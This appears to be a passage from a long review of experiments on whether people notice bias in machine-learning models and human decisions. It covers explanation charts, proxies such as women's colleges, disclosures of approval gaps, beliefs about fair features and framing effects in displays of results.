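Two details of the design could distort the results. Both models share training data, so a case-based explanation of a given refusal would be identical for both, and participants could not use it to tell the models apart. Participants would also see only refusals. If the unfair model decided by gender alone, every refused applicant would have the same gender, and participants might notice this whichever explanation they saw.

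### A fairer loan model

The second experiment in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* compared ratings of a fairer and a less fair model. The original loan model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. It also approved 27% of people over 37, the median age, and 5.4% of younger people. The researchers trained a second model to satisfy demographic parity for both sex and age, which reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%. They showed each model to a separate group, using the same composite chart.

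Viewers rated the fairer model as less biased than the original (d = −0.33) and trusted it more (d = 0.44), while comprehension changed little (d = −0.16). A d of 0.33 means that a random viewer of the original model would give a higher bias score than a random viewer of the fairer one about 59% of the time. This figure is approximate because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and the researchers found that they didn't.

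If scores varied as much as in the six-chart comparison, perceived bias fell by about 2.5 points out of 28, or roughly one fewer objection for every three scenarios. That seems small for a change from a model that approved men and women at very different rates to one trained to approve them at nearly the same rate.

Changing only the chart had a similar effect. The extra graphs in the third experiment lowered perceived bias by 0.27, or about 58% on the same scale. If each participant is counted once, both estimates have a margin of error of about ±0.32, so the data can't show which effect is larger. With that margin, the true effect of the fairer model could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.65.

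The experiment measured sensitivity, but it can't show whether the chart meets Schoeffer and Kuehl's full criterion. It had no group without explanations, and Kaufman and colleagues report the size of the difference but not the average rating of either model. A d of 0.33 could mean that most people thought the second model was fair, or that most still thought it was biased, but somewhat less so.

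Some people still objected to the second model simply because its features included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys considered the model they saw discriminatory, whether it was the fair or the biased one. The researchers suggest that a dataset with only two genders may have made these participants feel excluded, which is a reasonable complaint but is unrelated to the gap between men and women.

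### The disparity or the bar for sex

The two models differed in more than their approval rates. Sex was an important feature in the original model but not in the fairer one, so its bar on the chart also changed. Other bars could have changed too, because the fairer model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, while the original built its trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. The two models may also have made different decisions, including for the man and woman who were identical except for sex.

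A chart should change when the model does, but this makes the ratings hard to interpret. Someone who compared approval rates in their head and someone who only looked at the bar for sex would both have rated the second model as less biased.

To tell whether ratings follow the disparity in approval rates or the chart's bar for sex, researchers would need four models, covering every combination of equal or unequal approval rates and a large or negligible role for sex. Kaufman and colleagues compared two of these, an unequal model that relied on sex and a more equal one that didn't. If ratings follow the disparity, a model with unequal approval rates should look biased even without a bar for sex. If they follow the bar, a model with equal approval rates should look biased whenever sex affects individual scores.

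*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested part of this question by changing the explanations while keeping the AI's recommendations the same. In the study, 600 participants read 14 short online biographies and judged whether each described a professor or a teacher. One group saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", another saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns, and a third saw no highlights.

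The highlights were real LIME explanations. The researchers had trained two models with entirely different vocabularies, then chosen biographies on which both made the same prediction. Many of the recommendations followed gender stereotypes:

| True occupation | Women misclassified | Men misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Teacher | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

The disparity in errors was therefore large and identical for all three groups. Yet the average fairness rating was 3.53 out of 5 with job-related words and 2.54 with gendered words. The published figures imply a Cohen's d of about 1.1, or about 78% on the same scale as before. This effect is more than three times that of making the loan model fairer, although the two studies used different questions and tasks.

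The questions explain part of this result. The rating averaged three items about the AI's procedures, including one on whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. Someone who objects to predicting a person's job from pronouns can be expected to answer differently in the two groups. The models could also have had different error rates on other biographies. Still, a high rating in this study did not indicate that the recommendations shown treated men and women equally.

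People who rated the AI as less fair overruled it more often, but they were no better at judging when to do so. Those who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. The ratio of helpful to harmful corrections was about the same at every level of perceived fairness.

Highlighting gendered words made participants' errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10, while job-related highlights widened it. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups of participants, at 57% to 59%. According to Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, people who saw gendered words highlighted were more likely to overrule a stereotyped recommendation whether or not it was right, so they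 were no better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

### Which explanations exposed which problem

Dodge and colleagues had also compared a less biased model with a more biased one. Their model predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, based on their race, age, severity of charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. They trained one version on the raw records and another on records they had processed to reduce racial bias. Both versions kept race as a feature, but its weight against African American defendants fell from 0.177 to −0.036. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67.1% and 67.6%.

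Even in the raw version, race had only a modest effect on individual predictions. The model was a logistic regression, so its weight of 0.177 for race multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by about 1.19. If the model gave a white defendant a 50% chance of reoffending, it would give an otherwise identical Black defendant about 54%. Race could therefore change the final yes-or-no prediction only in borderline cases. The researchers found 23 of these in the test data.

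This let them study both bias in the model as a whole, which they varied between participants, and unfairness in particular cases, where changing only the defendant's race would reverse the prediction. Each of the 160 participants saw one version of the model and one of the four explanation styles, so about 20 people saw each combination. Each participant judged six defendants. For two of them, changing only their race would reverse the raw model's prediction.

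Participants rated the processed model as fairer than the raw one (p = 0.03, after accounting for their prior views). They also gave lower ratings to the cases where race had made the difference (p < 0.001). The explanation styles affected the second result:

| Style | What participants saw | Effect on fairness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Plus and minus signs showing each feature's weight | Exposed the race-dependent cases less well than counterfactuals; reassured people who already trusted machine learning |
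| Demographic | How often people in each category had the predicted outcome | Similar to input influence, but with weaker evidence |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the defendant's features that would reverse the prediction | Exposed the race-dependent cases best, among people who objected to using race |
| Case-based | How many identical past defendants had the predicted outcome | Possibly exposed these cases better than input influence; ratings tended to be lower overall |

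Counterfactuals probably worked well because, in a race-dependent case, participants could read directly that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. With input influence, they would have had to work out that the defendant was close enough to the cutoff for a small weight to matter.

The evidence for these differences between styles is limited. Counterfactuals exposed the race-dependent cases significantly better than input influence (p = 0.02), but the comparison with demographic explanations was borderline (p = 0.07). The researchers had expected counterfactuals to be most revealing for the raw model, where race mattered more. Their first analysis found no evidence of this (p = 0.66). The effect became significant (p = 0.03) only after they included participants' views on using race, so it needs to be confirmed in a new sample. The paper doesn't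 identify any style as best at exposing bias in the model as a whole.

Ratings depended heavily on participants' prior views. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor didn't rate the raw model as less fair than the processed one. They may have understood both models and not minded the difference. This is why Schoeffer and Kuehl wanted to check whether participants accept the definition of fairness before testing whether they can detect violations of it.

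The visible role of race is a confound here too, because it shrank along with the bias. The researchers checked the weight on race, but they do not report how the two models' predictions or errors differed between racial groups. Their results show that people respond to direct bias, but do not show whether they respond to a measured disparity.

The race-dependent cases were also all close calls. The raw model's average confidence in them was only 52%. One participant who saw a case-based explanation complained that it compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom just over half had reoffended. This complaint is about weak evidence and would apply even if race played no part. Some of the lower ratings for these cases may therefore reflect uncertainty about the prediction, especially with case-based explanations. Across the test data, 16% of the case-based explanations contradicted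 the prediction they were supposed to support, because most of the identical defendants had the opposite outcome.

Schoeffer and Kuehl also argue that lay people may find recidivism harder to relate to than lending, and that the single fairness question in this study is too crude. Their own design would address both points, but it would not remove the confound with the visible feature. Their unfair model relies on gender, so its explanations would make gender prominent too.

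### The same errors from a person and a model

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, varied a disparity without changing which features people saw. They showed 179 US crowdworkers predictions about whether ten loan applicants would repay. The study used no explanation charts. Participants read a short profile of each applicant and the predicted chance of repayment, then learned whether the applicant had repaid, so they saw outcomes for both men and women.

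To keep real differences between men and women from affecting the results, the researchers assigned each past applicant a gender at random. They then created two sets of predictions with the same number of errors:

| | Biased predictions | Unbiased predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid but had been rated high-risk | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Women who repaid but had been rated high-risk | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
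| Errors in total | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The biased set fails equal opportunity by the largest possible margin, and the unbiased set satisfies it. The two sets are equally accurate, so a participant who only counted mistakes would have no reason to prefer either. The researchers also told some participants that a credit analyst had made the predictions and told the others that a statistical model had made them.

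Participants rated the statistical model as less fair than the analyst (d = −0.33), although both made the same predictions. Making Kaufman and colleagues' loan model fairer had an effect of the same size on ratings. The match is a coincidence, since the studies used different scales, but it shows how much a fairness rating can depend on something other than the decisions.

Participants rated the analyst and the model about equally until they saw the first error, after which ratings fell for both. Among people who saw biased predictions, perceived fairness fell further for the model than for the analyst (d = −0.43), but the difference wasn't significant among those who saw unbiased predictions. Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge a model especially harshly for biased mistakes.

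That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A significant difference in one condition and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the two conditions differ, and the paper reports no test comparing them directly. A first error is also weak evidence of bias. If one woman repaid after the model had rated her high-risk, the error could be part of a pattern or an ordinary mistake, and participants had to see more cases to find out which.

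The paper also doesn't report an overall test of whether biased predictions received lower fairness ratings than unbiased ones. In the comparisons it does report, participants gave similar ratings to a biased analyst and an unbiased model. After the first error, they seemed to find the biased analyst slightly more acceptable than the unbiased one, though this result was borderline. With about 45 people in each of the four groups, the study would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so similar ratings don't prove that people were indifferent to the bias.

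A general dislike of algorithms should lower the ratings of both models in a comparison, so it shouldn't affect sensitivity much. But some objections to Kaufman and colleagues' fairer model may have been to letting a model decide at all.

In their comments, some participants showed that they had detected the disparity. One noticed that the biased model never predicted that a woman would repay, whatever her job, salary or loan history. Among the comments that the researchers could classify, 8 of the 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with only 4 of the 44 about the analyst. But two participants who saw the biased analyst described the analyst as fair, and one who saw the unbiased model thought it was strongly biased by gender, although it had made the same number of mistakes about men and women.

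## Protected features, proxies and what people notice

Mok and colleagues varied the disparity and kept the visible features the same, whereas Goyal and colleagues kept the disparity the same and varied the feature behind it. Some people saw a loan model biased through gender, and others saw one biased through the applicant's university. Goyal and colleagues also varied whether people saw explanations and what people learned about the bias.

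### A loan model biased through gender or university

The researchers started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a micro-lending website. US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the records don't include it. The researchers invented a gender for each borrower so that 40% of women and 60% of men had repaid on time. For the indirect version, they also invented a university for each borrower and left gender out of the model. Most were mixed, but some were women's colleges, which made university a strong proxy for gender. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so prestige shouldn't have affected the results.

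The model was a logistic regression that used 14 features of each loan plus either gender or university. Participants saw only five of the 14 (the loan's amount and category, and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state), along with gender or university. Explanations showed a bar for each visible feature, blue if the feature counted towards repaying on time and red if it counted towards paying late.

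The 350 participants judged ten applicants with the model's help and rated its fairness. They then all learned that the model had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which breaks the four-fifths rule, before judging ten more applicants and rating the model again. The applicant information included gender for 119 participants and universities for 231. In total, 206 participants saw explanations. Between the two rounds, some of those who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The rest of that group read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with an example about zip codes and race.

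### What participants could work out by counting

In each round, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay. Five favourable predictions can't be divided equally between two groups of five, so this split is as close to equal as possible.

Such a split is almost no evidence of bias. By this report's own calculation, a model that approved half of each group would produce exactly this result 9.8% of the time. A model that approved 40% of women and 60% of men would produce it 11.9% of the time, only 1.2 times as often. If a second round gave the same result, the ratio would rise only to 1.5.

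Participants who saw universities couldn't count women and men unless they recognised the women's colleges. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. So before the disclosure, nobody had much evidence about approval rates, and a large difference in fairness ratings would have to come from something else.

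### Explanations exposed only the direct bias

The table compares people who saw explanations with people who didn't, before the disclosure. Asterisks mark differences that were significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

| Effect of explanations | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points* | −3 points |
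| Women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

Explanations made people rate the model as much less fair when the bias came through gender (the published statistics imply a Cohen's d of about −0.95). They made no clear difference when it came through university (95% range for the effect: −0.06 to +0.28), and the study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny fall in the rating.

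Participants' comments may explain why they missed the proxy. Without explanations, people judged the colleges by their own impressions, and some thought it was good that an applicant had been to college at all. With explanations, they tended to accept the model's assessment. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The red bar reflected the model's bias against women, but this participant took it as information about the college. Explanations also made the university model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, so people felt they understood it better even though they missed its main fault.

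Goyal and colleagues conclude that people who generally trust AI are less likely to notice indirect bias, but no less likely to notice direct bias. The evidence for this contrast is weak. In the comparison of people with and without explanations, trust had an estimated effect of 1.54 on ratings of the university model and 1.31 on ratings of the gender model. The effect for the gender model missed the corrected threshold for significance (p = 0.046), but about half as many people had rated it.

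### Decisions became less equal in both versions

Explanations made participants' decisions less equal whether or not they noticed the bias. Acceptance of women fell by 13 points, equivalent to about two in three participants rejecting one more of the five women. In the university version, the fall was equivalent to about one in three participants doing so. The effects on the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates in the two versions (−0.13 and −0.10) were too similar to tell apart.

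Participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's, which had a ratio of 0.67, but explanations moved them closer to the model's. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. They cite similar results from Wang, Liang and Yin's study of bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants stopped seeing the AI's predictions.

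Part of the effect may come from how the researchers counted the answers. They treated "neutral" as agreement with the model. Some participants who objected to the use of gender answered "neutral" for women the model predicted would pay late, and each of these answers counted as a refusal.

Agreeing with the model's bias also made decisions slightly more accurate, by 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the university version, because women in the constructed data were less likely to repay. The model predicted that 40% of women and 60% of men would repay, which failed demographic parity but matched the base rates. A participant who cared more about accurate predictions than equal approval rates could have known about the gap and still considered the model fair.

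### What changed when people learned about the bias

The next table shows how the same people's ratings and decisions changed from the first round to the second.

| What participants saw | Fairness rating | Gave unfairness as a reason | Women's acceptance rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | | | |
| No explanations; approval gap | −0.29 | +10 points | +0.09 |
| Explanations; approval gap | −0.01 | +7 points | +0.09 |
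| **University** | | | |
| No explanations; approval gap | −0.21 | +4 points | +0.04 |
| No explanations; approval gap and colleges' link to gender | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 |
| Explanations; approval gap | −0.43* | +3 points | +0.10* |
| Explanations; approval gap and colleges' link to gender | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* |

The most surprising result is in the first row, for the 51 people who saw gender on the profiles but no explanations. When they read that the model favoured men by 60% to 40%, their average rating fell by only 0.29, which wasn't significant after correction. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the disclosure had little effect because people already considered the gender model unfair. That is plausible for people who saw explanations, but the people who didn't had rated the model 0.89 points higher, so their ratings had plenty of room to fall.

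A bar for gender therefore seems to have lowered ratings more than an explicit statement of the gap did. The comparison isn't exact, because the bar's effect is a difference between separate groups of people, while the statement's effect depends on people changing an answer they had already given, which they may have been reluctant to do.

For the university model, the disclosures worked best when shown with explanations. Learning which colleges were associated with women made people more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model (+22 points, compared with +3 for those who learned only about the gap). The additional effect of this information on the fairness rating was less certain. Without it, some participants objected to the weight given to university but didn't connect it to gender. One found it "hilarious" that the borrower's state and university mattered so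 much.

The disclosures may not fully explain the second-round changes. Nobody completed both rounds without a disclosure, so simply raising the subject of fairness or judging ten more applicants could also have lowered the ratings.

The disclosures also improved decisions less than the table suggests. When shown with explanations, they raised the ratio for the university model by 0.10 to 0.16, but this mostly offset the harm the explanations had done. People who saw both explanations and disclosures made decisions about as fair as those of people who saw neither (the ratios differed by −0.03 to +0.03), yet they rated the gender model 1.01 points lower and the university model 0.27 to 0.46 points lower. Some people accepted the bias even after reading about it, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

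### Which mistakes people corrected

Schoeffer and colleagues also separated ratings from decisions in their experiment on professors' and teachers' biographies. The gendered highlights included obvious signs of gender, such as pronouns, and proxies such as "dance", "art" and "engineering". The low fairness rating for the gendered model therefore can't show how people would react to proxies alone.

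People overrode more of the AI's recommendations when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related words highlighted (p = 0.005). The next table compares each group with people who saw no highlights. A helpful override corrects a mistake by the AI, and a harmful one replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong answer.

| Highlighted words | Biographies | Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides |
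|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | Women | Possibly more (p = 0.083) | No clear change (p = 0.110) |
| Gendered | Men | No clear change (p = 0.588) | Possibly more (p = 0.078) |
| Job-related | Women | No clear change (p = 0.834) | More (p = 0.013) |
| Job-related | Men | Fewer (p = 0.011) | Fewer |

Overrides can make error rates for women and men more equal even if people can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The AI labelled six women as teachers, and three of them were professors. If a participant overrules two of these six labels at random, on average one override will correct a mistake and the other will create one, so the total number of errors stays the same. But the share of women professors mistaken for teachers falls from 3 in 4 to 2 in 4, and the share of women teachers mistaken for professors rises from none to 1 in 3. Both changes bring women's error rates closer to those of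 men, whom the AI tended to label as professors.

The gendered highlights similarly narrowed the gap in errors between women and men. Participants mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers. People considered the model with job-related highlights fairer, but those highlights widened the gap by leading them to accept more of the AI's "professor" labels for men, including wrong ones.

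In the loan study, by contrast, explanations that showed gender lowered the fairness rating and made decisions less equal, possibly because the charts also showed ordinary grounds for refusal, such as the loan amount or the applicant's job. A participant could disregard gender and still find support for the model's prediction. In the biographies, every highlighted word came from the gendered vocabulary, so someone who rejected those words had little reason to follow the AI. The loan study also measured acceptance rates instead of errors, and it allowed neutral answers. Schoeffer and colleagues note that real models may highlight a mixture of gendered and job-related words, which they didn't test.

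### Beliefs about which features are fair

People may judge a model by its features because they have opinions about features and little information about outcomes. In their review, Starke and colleagues found six studies of which features people consider fair to use. One of the most detailed, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), surveyed 576 Americans about basing bail decisions on ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses. Race and gender were not among the ten.

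Participants rated how fair it was to use each feature and how far it had each of eight properties. In the smaller sample, of 196 online workers, the average fairness rating ranged from 6.4 out of 7 for the current charges to 2.7 for education and behaviour at school. Most of these workers considered five of the ten features unfair.

The next table shows how each property was related to the odds that a participant from either sample would call a feature fair. The odds are the probability of calling it fair divided by the probability of calling it unfair. A figure of 2 would mean that the odds doubled with each extra point on the property's seven-point scale.

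| Belief about the feature | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the outcome | × 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | × 1.27 |
| People can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can create a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| It can be caused by membership of a protected group | × 1.03 (not significant) |

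Relevance mattered far more than any other property. If someone is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, a three-point rise in its perceived relevance multiplies the odds of "fair" by 2.47³ ≈ 15, which raises the probability from 50% to about 94%. The same rise in perceived harm to protected groups would lower the probability only from 50% to about 46%, and that small effect could be due to chance.

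This may explain why people miss proxies. Someone looking at a loan chart can easily see how weekly hours might be relevant to repaying a loan, but not whether they disadvantage women. If relevance largely determines whether people accept a feature, a proxy with an obvious connection to the decision will seem fair. People may object more to an irrelevant feature that has no effect on the gap between groups than to this kind of proxy.

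The survey doesn't prove that people are indifferent to disparities. Participants disagreed widely about which features would harm protected groups, and if many were guessing, their guesses would predict little about their fairness judgements. According to the summary in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), people do consider it less fair to use a feature if it increases the disparity in a model's predictions. Relevance may also matter less than it appears, because someone who dislikes a feature for another reason might call it irrelevant too.

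### Objecting to a feature on principle

A person who calls a model unfair because it uses applicants' sex may believe only that a bank shouldn't treat a woman differently from an otherwise identical man. This is a view about procedure rather than approval rates, so evidence that the bank approves men and women equally often wouldn't refute it.

*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all its features fair to use. Adding a feature can never raise this share. If 26% of people accept the use of gender, a model that includes gender can't score above 26%, however equal its outcomes are.

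The paper argues that people are good at judging whether a feature is relevant, reliable, private or chosen, but bad at predicting how using it will affect outcomes, which researchers can measure directly from data. It therefore also asks people whether a feature would still be fair if it made predictions more accurate, or if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. In its two criminal justice datasets, models limited to features that people considered fair also had reasonably equal outcomes, although they were less accurate.

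Some people's objection to using a protected attribute, though, depends on the consequences. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) asked members of the US public, computer scientists and lawyers about tools that predict the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Most people preferred tools that ignored race and gender. Some then read a short passage explaining that ignoring these features could lead to more Black or female defendants being detained. For example, gender-blind tools can overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. Support for using race and gender rose substantially in all three groups.

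Hardly any participants mentioned outcomes when they explained their preferences in their own words. But when they had to choose between a reason about process and one about outcomes, a sizeable minority chose outcomes, and these people accounted for much of the shift. Nyarko and colleagues call them "closet consequentialists". They may treat excluding sex as a rule of thumb for protecting women. If so, their judgement of a model could be wrong by their own standards.

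Other people seem to object more firmly. Nyarko and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 100 online workers in which 26% considered it fair to use gender in such predictions, and 55% considered it fair if it made the predictions more accurate. For race, the figures were 21% and 42%, so most workers still didn't consider it fair even when it improved accuracy.

An algorithm that ignores a protected attribute can also make people's decisions less equal. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants evaluated people with the help of an algorithm that either did or didn't take gender into account. Women and men received nearly the same evaluations on average when the algorithm used gender, and the gap was larger when it didn't. One explanation is that people who overestimate the differences between women and men keep relying on their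 own beliefs when the algorithm doesn't provide information about gender.

Rabinovitch, Vu and Shalvi found that people often choose not to learn job candidates' gender or race, despite knowing that going without this information will make their hiring decisions more biased, according to the Amsterdam School of Economics' *bias is not colour blind* (2025). The researchers were investigating whether people do this to protect their social image. If so, some objections to a bar for sex in an explanation chart may have more to do with how using sex as a feature looks to others than with principle or outcomes.

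To tell these motives apart, researchers could ask people to rate a model that uses sex, show them that it approves men and women at the same rate, and ask them again. Ratings should improve if they were based on an estimate of the gap, but not if they were based on a principle about procedure. Goyal and colleagues did nearly the reverse with their university model. Ratings fell when people learned about the gap, at least among those who had explanations or also learned about the women's colleges. This suggests that some of them had accepted the model because they didn't know how it treated women.

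## What people conclude from results shown by group

Some people in Goyal and colleagues' experiment seem to have accepted a biased loan model because they didn't know how often it approved women. An obvious remedy is to show people how groups differ. Researchers have tried this with three kinds of subgroup information:

- Training data: who appears in the examples the model learned from, such as the share of women in the bank's records of past loans.
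- Performance: how often the model approves or misjudges each group, such as 52% approval for men and 38% for women.
- Feature contributions: how much each feature adds to the gap between groups, such as the part that comes from weekly hours.

Only performance figures state a disparity directly. Skewed training data may cause one, and feature contributions divide one into parts.

### Skewed training data

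Suppose a system learns to recognise emotions from photographs in which every happy face is white and every unhappy face is Black. Sorting these photographs by skin colour alone would give the right answer every time, so the system may learn to do that. It would then misread happy Black people and unhappy white people.

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, by Chen, Jang and Sundar, reports three experiments on whether people notice this kind of skew. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the unhappy faces mostly Black. In the second, participants saw training data that lacked some racial groups, such as a set with only white faces for both emotions. A system trained on that set would not learn to link race with emotion, but it would also have no examples of Black faces to learn from. The third experiment compared five sets of photographs: happy white and unhappy Black faces, the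 reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a mixture with no link between race and emotion.

Most participants in all three experiments said they noticed no bias, according to Penn State. People did perceive bias when the system read white people's expressions well and Black people's badly. Chen says people who saw this ignored the training photographs and judged the system by its results.

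The answers also depended on participants' race. White people made up most of the sample in the first two experiments, so the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants for the third. Black participants were more likely than white ones to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The reverse set, with happy Black and unhappy white faces, links race to emotion just as strongly, so someone checking for that link should have objected to both sets. Black participants may instead have been reacting to a negative portrayal of their own group, or to a stereotype they already knew.

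People understandably found performance easier to judge. To call the system biased because of its training data, participants had to notice that race and emotion went together, realise that the system could learn this pattern, and expect it to cause errors. Participants who missed different steps would have given the same answer. To judge performance, they only had to compare the errors for the two groups. Relying on performance is also reasonable in principle, since skewed data doesn't always produce a biased model, but people who do so will object only after the system has made unequal errors.

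Information about training data can also reassure people too easily. *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which 597 people expected more fairness from a system, and trusted it more, when there were signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it. But a training set can have equal numbers of each race and still be seriously skewed. If it contains 500 happy white faces and 500 unhappy Black faces, the system can learn to use skin colour as a sign of unhappiness.

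### One case at a time or all together

People who see a model's results one case at a time have to add them up themselves. In *Cognitive Biases in the Perception of Discrimination*, Crosby, Clayton and colleagues (1986) gave people information about pay at an invented company. Participants were more likely to perceive sex discrimination when they saw the figures for the whole company together than when they saw the same information case by case.

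Single cases can hide a pattern, as an invented example shows. In a company's sales department, a man with 10 years' experience and a performance score of 6 earns $50,000, while a woman with 6 years' experience and a score of 8 earns $46,000. In accounts, a man again earns $50,000 and a woman $46,000, but he has 6 years' experience and a score of 8, while she has 10 years' experience and a score of 6. Someone who looks only at sales may think the company rewards experience, while someone who looks only at accounts may think it rewards performance. Across both departments, the men and the women each average 8 years' experience and a score of 7, but the men earn $4,000 more.

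*Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) cites Crosby and colleagues' work among other evidence that individual cases of possible discrimination are often ambiguous. Explanation charts like Ana's are ambiguous in the same way, because each one shows several possible reasons for a single refusal. This is a good reason to add group totals, but totals can mislead people too.

### The accepted or the rejected

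A school's applicants for teaching jobs are 20% women and 80% men, all equally qualified, and the principal hires half of them. Women make up 20% of those hired and 20% of those rejected, so the principal has hired half of the women and half of the men.

Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, described this case to 448 Americans. Some were told the percentages of men and women among the people hired, and others were told the percentages among those rejected. Everyone knew the make-up of the applicants, so either group could easily have worked out what the other saw. Participants then rated the principal on a scale where 5 meant no discrimination and higher numbers meant discrimination against women. On average, people who saw who was hired thought the principal was discriminating against women (5.64), while people who saw who was rejected thought the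 discrimination was against men (4.53).

Hsee and Li explain this by saying that people overlook the half of the results they don't see and compare the half they do see with an even split. When the researchers asked a separate sample what the ideal percentage of women would be among those hired and among those rejected, the median answer was 50% for both, although only 20% of applicants were women.

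The next experiment varied both the real disparity and the display. The 606 participants read about a company whose staff was 30% Southerners and 70% Northerners, and which laid off half of its staff. The percentages of employees kept, shown in the table, follow from the figures that Hsee and Li gave participants. Ratings run from 1 to 9, and higher numbers mean more perceived discrimination against Southerners.

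| | Southerners kept | Northerners kept | Rating by people who saw who stayed | Rating by people who saw who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company favours Northerners | 17% | 64% | 8.07 | 6.57 |
| Company favours Southerners | 83% | 36% | 5.51 | 4.36 |

Reversing which group was favoured changed the average rating by 2.4 points, and changing the display changed it by 1.3. The ratings therefore followed the disparity, but the display had more than half as much influence. In the second row, the company kept Southerners at more than twice the rate of Northerners. Yet people who were shown who stayed rated it as roughly neutral, and if anything slightly unfair to Southerners, probably because half the remaining staff were Southern and half were Northern.

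Inattention doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, Hsee and Li paid people for accurate judgements and tested their comprehension. The effect remained among the 96% who answered every comprehension question correctly and could work out the missing half of the results.

Whether people see who passed or who failed can also affect what they do. In one experiment, participants learned that a research assistant would grade their essays about the 2020 US election. The assistant had already passed half of the Biden supporters and half of the Trump supporters, but there were three times as many Biden supporters. Among participants who supported Biden, 11% wanted a different assistant after seeing who passed, compared with 51% after seeing who failed.

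A simple prompt removed the difference in ratings between people who saw admissions and people who saw rejections. Hsee and Li told 604 people about a college that had admitted half of its applicants from each side of a city. Without the prompt, the average rating was 5.55 among people who saw who was admitted and 4.72 among people who saw who was rejected. When the researchers first asked people to calculate the other half of the results, which gave them no new information, the averages were 4.97 and 4.95.

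These experiments were about decisions by people and organisations, so the effect might be larger or smaller for a model, but the same arithmetic applies. If two-thirds of a bank's applicants are men and it approves both sexes at the same rate, men will make up two-thirds of both the approved and the refused applicants. The bank could then look biased against women in a chart of approvals and against men in a chart of refusals. Showing the approval rate for each sex avoids this because each rate takes the number of applicants into account.

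Verma, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Resource Allocation Tools to Promote Fair Allocation*, found something similar when people divided money between two charity programmes that helped different numbers of people. Showing the total for each group led people to divide the money unfairly, but showing the amount each person would receive seemed to reduce the problem.

### Choosing between a fair model and a profitable one

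A disparity should be easiest to notice when a display puts the results for men and women side by side, as Gaba and colleagues did with their investment models. In each of 48 rounds, participants chose between a fair model and a biased one with a higher average return. The researchers varied which gender the biased model favoured and whether participants were investing their own money or a client's. Each display showed the returns for men and women but not the average return or the gap, so participants had to work these out.

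Women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time, and men 35.9%. This difference is almost as large as the 15-point advantage of text over bar charts reported earlier. The next table shows how often people chose the fair model in each situation.

| Situation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Own money, biased model favours their gender | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Own money, biased model favours the other gender | 49.6% | 68.5% |
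| Client's money, biased model favours their gender | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| Client's money, biased model favours the other gender | 41.7% | 58.4% |

When people invested their own money, women chose the fair model 42 points more often if the alternative was biased against women than if it was biased against men, and men chose it 32 points more often if the bias was against men. The biased models were as biased against men as against women overall, so people who cared only about equality would have chosen the fair model equally often in both cases. Self-interest is an obvious reason for the difference, since a man can choose the fair model simply because it pays him more than a model biased against men.

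The differences fell to 17 points for women and 7 for men when people invested for a client whose gender they didn't know. These people had nothing to gain, but they may have noticed a bias more easily, or minded it more, when it was against people like themselves.

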